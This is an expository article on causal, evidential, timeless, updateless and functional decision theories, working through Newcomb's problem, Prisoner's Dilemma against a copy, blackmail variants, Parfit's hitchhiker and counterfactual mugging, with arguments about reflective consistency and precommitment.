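# Updateless and logical decision theories, and the problem of staying consistent under reflection

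## Decision theories, policies and consistency under reflection

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. An agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have argued mainly over two theories, causal and evidential decision theory. The two recommend the same option in most everyday choices but differ in special cases, especially when somebody has predicted what the agent will do. Updateless and logical decision theories are newer proposals, most of which date from 2009 or later. Their proponents object that an agent who follows either of the older theories will sometimes look ahead and prefer to follow a different one. They try to describe an agent that would have no such preference.

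### Expected utility and two ways to compute it

All these theories share a core. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome would be if the agent performed the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome if a) × U(outcome)

The agent should perform the act with the highest expected utility. If utility is just money, a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected utility of $50.

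*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats the disagreement between rival decision theories as one about how to interpret the word "if". It quotes the philosopher James Joyce's remark that such theories differ over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability. Write A for what the agent does and U for the utility it ends up with. The EDT agent chooses the act a that maximises

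E(U | A = a),

the utility it would expect on learning that it had done a. In other words, it picks the act that would be the best news.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. The usual formal version relies on causal graphs, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The CDT agent chooses the act that maximises

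E(U | do(A = a)).

To compute the do-expression, one removes every arrow into A, sets A to a, and recomputes the probabilities of the variables downstream of A. All other variables keep their original probabilities.

Suppose a sensible woman can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditioning on her taking the $1 means treating her choice as evidence that she had a reason, perhaps that a man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. Under an intervention, her taking the $1 is not evidence of anything, and she ends up with $99 less than she could have had.

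Versions of a medical example in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) have long counted in CDT's favour. In the example, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, but only because a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing helps in both groups, but learning that one chews is bad news because it is evidence of carrying the gene. A CDT agent therefore chews, while an EDT agent, at least in the plain form of the theory, abstains. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) reports widespread dissatisfaction with EDT for choosing actions because they would be good news, and calls CDT the modern academic standard.

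### Newcomb's problem

CDT also has an awkward case, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted one-boxing. She has already made her prediction and left.

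With dollars standing in for utility, the EDT agent computes:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It takes one box. (At one point Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, a slip: their own probabilities give $990,000.)

The CDT agent draws a graph with no arrow from its act to the contents of box B, because the predictor finished her work beforehand. Whatever probability p it gives to the box being full, that probability stays the same under either intervention:

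- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better for every value of p, so the CDT agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, and the agent usually gets $1,000.

EDT's answer needs two qualifications. First, an agent already certain that it will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so the conditional expectation for one-boxing is undefined. Second, defenders of the "tickle" argument hold that sophisticated agents can inspect their own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge removes the correlation between their act and the state of the world. EDT would then give the same answer as CDT, in Newcomb's problem as well as in the medical cases. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that some realistic processes of deliberation do have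 this effect, though he calls his proposal modest.

Both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer. Nozick still favoured two-boxing, though he granted that the case was less clear than the medical ones. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended CDT in 1978, conceded that one-boxers tend to leave as millionaires. They concluded that a good predictor who pays for predicted irrationality will make irrational people wealthy. Yudkowsky answers that the predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they reason, so the agent need only be someone who takes one box. Philosophers remain split. In a 2020 survey, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

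### Acts and policies, prior and updated beliefs

In Newcomb's problem the agent learns nothing before it acts. Usually an agent observes something first, and then it might be choosing either an act or a policy. An act is what it does now. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make, such as "take an umbrella if the forecast says rain, otherwise leave it at home". With two possible forecasts and two possible actions, there are four policies.

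An agent's beliefs also come in two versions, the prior and the posterior. The prior is the probabilities the agent holds before it takes its observations into account. It updates to the posterior by discarding the possibilities that its observations rule out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

An agent can wait for an observation, update on it, and pick the act that is best by its updated beliefs, as in CDT and EDT. Or it can use its prior beliefs to rank whole policies, choose the best one, and do whatever that policy assigns to the observation it makes. LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appeared, defines updateless decision theory by the second method on its reference page. Under this definition, the optimal agent is the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as estimated by its prior beliefs.

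Most of the time the methods agree, and it is easy to see why. Let π be a policy and π(x) the action it assigns to observation x. In ordinary cases the value of the policy splits into one term per observation:

E(U | π) = Σ P(x) × E(U | x, π(x))

Each term contains only the action for its own observation, so the best policy consists of the best act for each observation. The formula fails if the chance of seeing x, or what happens after x, depends on what the agent would do at x or in some other situation. Accurate predictors create this kind of dependence.

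LessWrong gives an everyday example. Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, revenge would take effort and gain her nothing, so her best act is to let it go. But if Bob can tell what kind of person she is, a policy of taking revenge may deter him from stealing, and Alice would rarely have to carry it out. Judged by the prior, that policy can therefore be better, even though it recommends a losing act if Bob does steal.

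Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that updates cannot always imitate one that selects policies, but an agent that selects policies can always behave as if it had updated, because doing what updating recommends is one of the policies it can choose.

### Inconsistency over time and under reflection

As an updating agent, Alice wants to be vengeful beforehand but would rather not be afterwards. Economists have long studied a more familiar conflict between earlier and later selves, which comes from impatience. Suppose somebody values a reward at its size divided by the number of weeks until it arrives. To this person, $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks are equally good. If both rewards are delayed by a further 52 weeks, the person clearly prefers the larger one, valuing it at 200/54 against 100/53. But half a week before the smaller reward is due, the $100 is worth 200 and the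 $200 only 133, so the person switches to the smaller reward. This is hyperbolic discounting, a common model of why people set an early alarm and then keep hitting the snooze button. Exponential discounting removes the conflict. If every week of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, the $200 is worth 1.8 times the $100 however far away the two rewards are.

The impatient person's preferences change as the date approaches. The cases that concern updateless and logical theories involve a narrower kind of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent departs from the plan it earlier judged best even though its preferences have stayed the same. One test, described on LessWrong, is to offer the agent a chance to commit early and see whether it strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment.

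A CDT agent can fail this test in Newcomb's problem. The day before the predictor examines it, the agent would choose to bind itself to take one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill box B. Without the binding, it takes both boxes the next day, with the same preference for $1,001,000 over $1,000,000 that it had the day before.

Yudkowsky fairly presents the causal theorists' reply that committing early causes the box to be full, while choosing late does not. On this view, the agent is comparing different things on the two days, so the reversal is only apparent. He counters that people who take one box do equally well whether they committed in advance or decided on the spot, and that outcomes should settle whether timing matters. He admits that he has not yet justified this standard, and a causal theorist has no reason to accept it.

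He therefore moves to a broader notion. A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would not choose to replace it, and reflectively inconsistent if the agent would rather have a different one. The causal theorist's reply does not help here. Even if no preference has reversed, a CDT agent that cares about money, can rewrite its own code and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor will judge, by its current standards, that a rewrite would earn it more money.

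Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes that its later procedure would choose differently, but a reflectively inconsistent agent need not be dynamically inconsistent. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that can check how you reasoned and will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. A maximiser of expected utility would rewrite itself to alphabetise on that occasion, but nobody would conclude that alphabetising is rational. He therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a procedure only in "fair" problems, where the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. His notion is also inexact, because as of 2010 he knew of no formal way to compare decision procedures in general, only within particular problems.

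### Two independent changes

An agent with fixed preferences can still break its plan for either of two reasons. It may learn something after making the plan and so use different probabilities when it acts. Or a prediction may already have been made by the time it acts, so that the act can no longer causally affect it. Updateless and logical decision theories make a separate change to deal with each.

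The first change is to choose a policy using the prior and then follow it. The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, in which a promise to pay looks profitable before a coin toss, but paying looks like a pure loss afterwards. The second change is to treat the choice as the output of a computation. If a predictor has worked out what the agent's procedure returns, her forecast depends on that output, and the agent takes this into account when choosing.

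Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) combined many of these ideas. In it, a program S receives an input X and computes what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z wherever S or an equivalent program runs. The program never explicitly updates its probabilities on X.

A decision theory can be updateless without intervening on the output of a computation, as Soares and Fallenstein show with an updateless variant of CDT. This variant selects policies but judges them only by their causal effects. It refuses to pay an ordinary blackmailer who acts on a prediction, but it still pays one whose prediction is based on a copy of the agent's source code taken before the agent could do anything about it. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, instead intervenes on the output of a computation but still updates on observations.

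| | Choice treated as an act | Choice treated as the output of a computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Decides by updated beliefs** | CDT, EDT | TDT |
| **Decides by the prior** | Updateless variant of CDT | Updateless decision theory (UDT), functional decision theory (FDT) |

The theories in the right-hand column are the logical family. They all need an account of what would happen if a fixed program returned a different output from the one it actually returns. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that no fully satisfactory account exists.

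### How the theories developed

Nozick's 1969 paper set the terms of the debate, and Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper gave the case for two-boxing a formal basis. The idea of choosing whole policies is older than the name "updateless". Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994. Gary Drescher defended one-boxing in his 2006 book *Good and Real*.

According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging on LessWrong on 19 March 2009, and Dai's post followed on 13 August. Dai wrote it partly because he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish his own theory soon. Within days, Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of the problems his theory left open.

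In Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, the agent picks the best output separately for each input. In February 2010 he revised the theory to UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses a complete policy at once. Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT appeared the same year. In work from 2012, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn independently reached the idea of treating a decision as something more abstract than a physical act. In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT, in which the agent chooses the output of its own decision function that would yield the best outcome. Levinstein and Soares published a paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

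## Why causal and evidential agents abandon their own plans

The CDT agent's reversal in Newcomb's problem is easier to follow in a game an agent plays against its own copy, where the two moves match because the same program runs twice.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

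| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their players are identical deterministic programs, and each knows that the other is identical. Whatever one does, the other will do. A CDT agent still treats the other player's move as independent of its own, because neither move causes the other. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, then:

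- cooperating is worth 2p
- defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating for every value of p. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each by both cooperating. Many decision theorists, including Gibbard and Harper, accept this as the rational result. The problem also arises with an imperfect copy. Against an opponent that matches the agent's move 90% of the time, cooperators average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defectors average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

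Now suppose the agent can rewrite its own decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein lay out four moments:

1. At t = 1 the agent, still on its own, may rewrite itself.
2. At t = 2 someone copies it.
3. At t = 3 each of the two programs may rewrite itself.
4. At t = 4 they play.

At t = 1, the copy will inherit any rewrite the agent makes. Becoming a cooperator would cause both players to cooperate and give the agent 2, while continuing to use CDT would give it 1, so it rewrites itself. If it waits until t = 3, a rewrite no longer affects the copy, which already exists. The agent calculates that becoming a cooperator would lower its payoff from 2p + 1 to 2p, so it doesn't change. The copy reasons the same way, and both defect.

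The agent wants the same thing at both moments and has learned nothing unexpected in between, since it knew at t = 1 that the copying was coming. The difference is in what it can still cause. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what each option would lead to. A CDT agent's preferences stay the same but its target changes, because at every moment it treats whatever has already happened as fixed.

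### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent would choose a bad replacement for its decision procedure, because it would judge the options by CDT's standards. This is their reply to the objection that an intelligent agent would foresee the problem and adopt a better procedure, so nobody else would need to work out what that procedure is.

When the agent rewrites itself at some time t, it ranks the possible successors by what each would cause from t onward. The highest-ranked successor keeps judging every later option from the causal standpoint of t. If a predictor studies the agent after t, the new code affects her prediction, so the successor takes only one box. If she studied the agent before t, nothing the agent does at t can affect her prediction, so the successor takes both boxes. The successor would therefore respond differently to two equally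 accurate predictors offering the same boxes and sums if one had studied the agent before t and the other after t.

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to show why the date matters. In the ordinary case, which they call counterfactual blackmail, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if the agent is sure to pay.

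Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not have done so if the agent had been certain to refuse. A CDT agent that gets a warning before the researcher obtains its code will therefore rewrite itself to refuse, and the researcher will not release the virus.

In retro blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original source code, and the agent knows this. The agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, but the researcher can work out from the original code whether it will do so. An agent whose original code led it to rewrite itself to refuse demands would never receive one.

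But a CDT agent regards the program in the researcher's hands as a separate thing whose behaviour it cannot influence. Let q be the probability that this program would decline the rewrite and pay. The researcher then releases the virus with probability q, whatever the agent itself does, and the agent's expected losses are:

- if it rewrites itself to refuse: q × $150 million
- if it stays as it is: q × $100 million

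The protection appears to cost q × $50 million, so the agent declines it. The program in the researcher's analysis declines it for the same reason, and the virus arrives. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of what the other program would do might pay $49 million to avoid the protective rewrite. An earlier opportunity would not help, because the original code is already in the past at the agent's first moment, so CDT never favours the change.

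The researcher's perfect foresight simplifies the arithmetic, but the weakness comes from the dates. Anyone with a program's original code could exploit this weakness, and the program's developers will normally have that code.

### Evidential agents and the arrival of news

An EDT agent cooperates with its copy because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. But it abandons its plans when it receives evidence that reached it only because of how it would respond. The blackmailer in Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem exploits this.

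The agent again trades on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts, again perfectly, whether the agent would pay $100 million on request. The researcher sends a message requesting the money if either there is a scandal or the agent would pay, but not both. The researcher explains this rule in the message.

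An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no influence on whether the scandal took place. The price of this habit appears when one compares the two policies before any message has come:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
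|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay on request** | Message comes; loses $100 million | No message; loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| **Refuse** | No message; loses nothing | Message comes; loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

At that stage the agent's policy gives no evidence about the scandal. An EDT agent would therefore accept the figures in the last column and bind itself to refuse if it could. If it has not bound itself, it pays when the message comes. A CDT agent favors refusing both before and after the message comes, because refusing does not cause the scandal.

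Yudkowsky and Soares's version of this story, which they call XOR blackmail, involves a rumour of termites, $1,000,000 of damage and a demand for $1,000. They prefer it to the medical examples as a test of EDT because the tickle defence does not help. The correlation comes from the blackmailer's rule, so an agent with perfect insight into its own motives still pays, even if it already knows that it will. It avoids paying only if it gives paying a probability of zero, in which case it cannot evaluate paying at all. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Joyce's complaint that a theory which works only for agents already convinced of the right answer cannot be called the correct theory of choice.

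Agents can also abandon their plans when no one is extorting them. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) retells a betting example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because that wins more if it has been told it will win and loses less if it has been told it will lose. It expects to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the tips because they contain no causally relevant information about the games, so it bets on the Yankees and expects to win $7. If the EDT agent could bind itself before hearing the first tip, it would commit to betting on the Yankees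 every time.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds another dynamic case in which EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents. He does not think such comparisons prove much, because for almost any two theories there are cases that favour each. In the betting example, the EDT agent also does worse by its own earlier estimate, a result that does not depend on comparing the two theories.

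### A case in which both theories fail

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift to the city, on condition that the agent withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory do not get out of the desert.

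Once in the city, a CDT agent keeps its money because paying would bring it no further benefit. An EDT agent also keeps its money, because it already knows it is safe and paying would be evidence only that it is $1,000 poorer. If the agents can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

Suppose she judges honest promises as accurately as lies. An agent that would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that would not pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. In the desert, causal and evidential agents would both give a lot for a device that forced them to pay later.

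Many people feel that the agent should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same people often make the opposite choice in a problem of the same form, Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Most people say that an agent who sees the million should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people respond to how each problem is described and, in the desert, to moral feeling as well, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who has saved your life. If so, the common verdict about the hitchhiker is poor evidence for any theory of rational choice. Causal and evidential agents are inconsistent whether or not that verdict is right, because both would judge beforehand that paying is the better plan and then refuse to pay.

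When the boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because it takes one box if it cannot see the contents and two if it can. This conflicts with economists' usual assumption that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning more.

### Theories that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms anticipated reflective consistency in 1982, when he called a rule "self-recommending" for a series of problems if it favours its own adoption there. Meacham makes the test precise. He defines a complete strategy as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem. Each problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, utilities and options. Relative to a particular set of beliefs and utilities, a rule recommends itself if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest.

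No sensible rule passes the test from every standpoint, and Meacham sets aside the cases where failing it is harmless. Someone who knows how a coin landed but will forget before she can bet on it has reason to prefer a strategy of always betting on that side. A person who expects to stop caring about others and care only about money has reason to restrain her later self. An alcoholic who expects to give in at the bar should stay at home, although going and not drinking would be better still. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs in the standard way, keep the same utilities and follow the rule.

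Both theories still fail. EDT fails on the transparent boxes. For CDT, Meacham uses a puzzle from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, sized 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he offers them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Taking any one piece doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many, so she gains by taking each one. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. By CDT's own standards, a rule of taking only the first hundred pieces would have been worth almost 1. It is unrealistic to assume that Eve can make infinitely many choices in two minutes, but the puzzle shows that a CDT agent can regret its rule even when nobody has predicted its behaviour.

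### Sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent who foresees that she will abandon her plan can respond in two ways. A sophisticated chooser works backward, predicting what she will do at the last choice and making her earlier choices in light of that prediction. In the desert, she sees that she would not pay once in the city, so she rules out any plan that involves paying. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out because she has adopted it, so she promises in the desert to pay and does so in the city.

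Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in a 1990 book. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats it as cooperation among an agent's successive selves. These selves can rule out certain later decisions, or follow earlier selves' recommendations, perhaps only up to a point. They mainly aim for a plan that no other feasible plan dominates, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every event and better in at least one. Once the selves cooperate at all, the sophisticated chooser's method of reasoning backward is at best an auxiliary tool.

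Resolute choice does not protect an agent that meets a blackmailer without warning. As Meacham notes, theories like McClennen's depend on the agent having made an earlier plan or commitment.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, used a sequence of two choices against CDT directly. In his Newcomb Insurance problem the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if and only if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The combined payoffs are:

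| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet "right"** | $125 | −$75 |
| **One box, bet "wrong"** | $75 | $75 |
| **Two boxes, bet "right"** | $25 | $25 |
| **Two boxes, bet "wrong"** | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated CDT agent first works out how it will bet. It trusts the predictor, so it will bet "right", and it ends up in the first row or the third, depending on what it thinks the prediction was. But whatever the prediction, the fourth row pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. So the agent makes one pair of choices while knowing that another pair would have left it better off.

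Ahmed uses this against the best-known argument for two-boxing, which rests on the principle that one should not choose an act if one knows that an identifiable alternative would be better. He holds that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts. According to a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that causal theorists cannot adopt the principle at all.

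In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz (2021) defends the principle for single acts but rejects it for sequences. He argues that an agent should make the most of what it controls, which at each stage is only its present choice, and should treat its later acts as it would another person's. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone.

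Another weakness of Ahmed's case is that a CDT agent may have no plan to abandon. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises this point against Ahmed's treatment of "myopic" agents, which choose their first step without allowing for what they will later do. Such an agent may lean towards one box because it expects that the prediction was two. But leaning towards one box makes it think that the predictor foresaw one box, and then "two boxes, bet 'wrong'" looks better, so its preference keeps changing as it deliberates. Schwarz likewise finds that an agent choosing among the four plans at the outset would not settle on any of them. He then restores the puzzle by letting the agent toss a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. The agent now has a stable plan, which is to toss the coin for the boxes and bet "wrong", and this is worth $75 on average. But in the version of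 CDT that Schwarz favours, an agent that chooses one step at a time takes one box, bets "right" and expects $125.

Unlike the hitchhiker, the agent here does better by departing from the plan than by following it. Newcomb Insurance is therefore weak evidence that inconsistency costs CDT agents money, but better evidence that CDT's advice can depend on whether one treats two choices as one problem or two, even when the agent learns nothing relevant between them. Schwarz accepts this consequence.

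### Is paying to bind oneself a fault?

Some causal theorists see nothing wrong with this pattern. *The Newcomb problem* (Burgess 2004) recommends committing to one box before the predictor gathers her information, but taking both boxes if one is still free to choose afterwards. Such a commitment looks like ordinary prudence. A firm may sign a contract with heavy penalties so that a supplier will trust it, and nobody concludes that the firm has a faulty theory of choice. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne reply more generally that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this inability is not a defect in their rationality.

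Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. They add that real commitments take foresight and can cost money. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, denies that an act is rational just because committing to it is. He compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which somebody will pay you for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. The payment gives you a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. If he is right, the causal theorist can concede that a disposition is worth having without conceding that the act it leads to is rational.

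Meacham has a different objection to the reply. He argues that an agent that can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and that good results in that problem do not excuse bad ones in the original. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not to blame for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories do avoid these results without binding, including his own "cohesive decision theory", under which an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do based on its initial beliefs.

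The comparison with everyday prudence is also only partly apt. People mostly restrain their later selves because they expect to forget something, want something else or give in to temptation, and Meacham's conditions exclude all of these. The firm's contract is a closer parallel, since its purpose is to convince another party. But the hitchhiker's driver can read the agent's intentions without a contract. The agent cannot honestly promise to pay because it knows that, by its own theory, it should not pay once it reaches the city. The causal theorist can explain why a binding device would be valuable to such an agent, but not why an agent that reasons correctly should need one.

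The reply also doesn't cover predictions that come too early. Meacham imagines a predictor who fills the boxes before the agent is born, so a CDT agent never has a chance to bind itself when it would help. Retro blackmail is even harder for the causal theorist, because the agent could bind itself but declines to. Soares and Fallenstein observe that even in ordinary blackmail, a CDT agent that had to design another agent to face the researcher would design one that refuses to pay, although it would pay if it were the one facing the virus.

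## Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

A CDT agent designing another agent to face the blackmailer compares complete patterns of behaviour before anything has happened, but when it is the one facing the virus, it compares only the acts still open to it. An updateless agent always chooses its own behaviour as a designer would, even after observing which situation it is in.

### The procedure

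An updateless agent works in four steps:

1. It lists every policy, meaning every way of assigning an action to each observation it might make.
2. It uses its prior to calculate the expected utility of each policy.
3. It keeps the policy with the highest expected utility.
4. It looks up the action that this policy assigns to the observation it has actually made.

The observation plays no part until the last step. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the calculation in full. In slightly simpler notation, the value of a policy π is

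EU(π) = Σ M(π, h) × U(h)

Here h is one complete history of everything the agent cares about, and U(h) is the utility of that history. M(π, h) is the probability that h would occur if the agent followed π. The sum runs over all possible histories. In Dai's theory the agent cares about how certain programs run, one of which may represent the physical universe, so h records a run of each program.

Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition". He assumes the agent has one and leaves open how to build it. The formula requires only that, for each policy, the probabilities of all the histories add up to 1. McAllister notes that M does not need access to the programs' source code, as long as it can supply these probabilities.

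The agent can do this calculation after the observation arrives, provided that it uses the prior. If a blackmailer surprises an updateless agent, the agent can still work out which policy it would have chosen, so, unlike a resolute chooser, it needs no earlier plan. A comment below *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a similar idea as a lookup table. If the agent's creator had enough time, they could write down the best output for every possible input, and the agent would return the entry for the input it received.

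### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict your choices, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You knew nothing about the deal before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also asks the reader to assume that the coin lands tails in practically every branch of a many-worlds universe, so almost no other version of you receives the $10,000.

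You have a choice to make only if the coin lands tails, which leaves two policies:

| | Tails (50%) | Heads (50%) | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on tails ignores what would have happened on heads. It compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. An updateless agent considers both outcomes and pays. People disagree about whether paying is rational, but the two calculations clearly lead to different choices.

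One reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar version. A lottery promoter comes to your house with the last two tickets, which cost $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you pay him back? Other readers objected that you have an ordinary reason to repay Bob, which is to stay on good terms with him. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize from a friend who wouldn't have repaid him. In Nesov's version, you will have no future dealings with Omega, and the prize depends explicitly on your willingness to pay.

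Causal and evidential agents abandon the policy of paying at different times, according to LessWrong. Suppose Omega predicts the agent's choice by copying the agent and running the copy. Before Omega makes the copy, a CDT agent would commit to paying, because the commitment would affect what the copy does. Once the copy exists, the CDT agent refuses, even if it does not yet know how the coin landed. An EDT agent would still commit at that point, because it treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. It refuses only after it learns that the coin landed tails.

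This analysis assumes that the agent is sure it is not the copy. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 50% chance it is the copy, and that it cares about the original's money either way. Paying then has a 50% chance of causing a $10,000 prize and a 50% chance of costing $100. A CDT agent with these beliefs would pay while still updating on the evidence.

The updateless verdict also depends on how likely the agent thought other deals were. Another comment on Nesov's post introduces No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you are certain to meet one of the two, and the prior probability that it will be No-mega is p. The policies are then worth:

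- pay Omega if it asks: (1 − p) × $4,950
- refuse: p × $10,000

Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updating agent that meets Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent has to consider it, because its policy for Omega also determines what it would have received from No-mega. Anyone who says that updateless agents pay is therefore assuming a prior in which rewards for refusing are rare enough.

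### Keeping a card secret

The conflict can arise without a figure like Omega announcing a prediction, as in a card game described in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). The game is played only once. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. He cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

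Alice has two possible observations and two actions, which gives her four policies. If Bob can work out which one she follows, her losses are:

| Alice's policy | Low card | High card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Show neither card** | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| **Show only a low card** | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| **Show only a high card** | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| **Show either card** | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

If Alice never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and says 50%, which costs her 0.5² = 0.25 dollars. If she follows any other policy, he can always tell which card she has.

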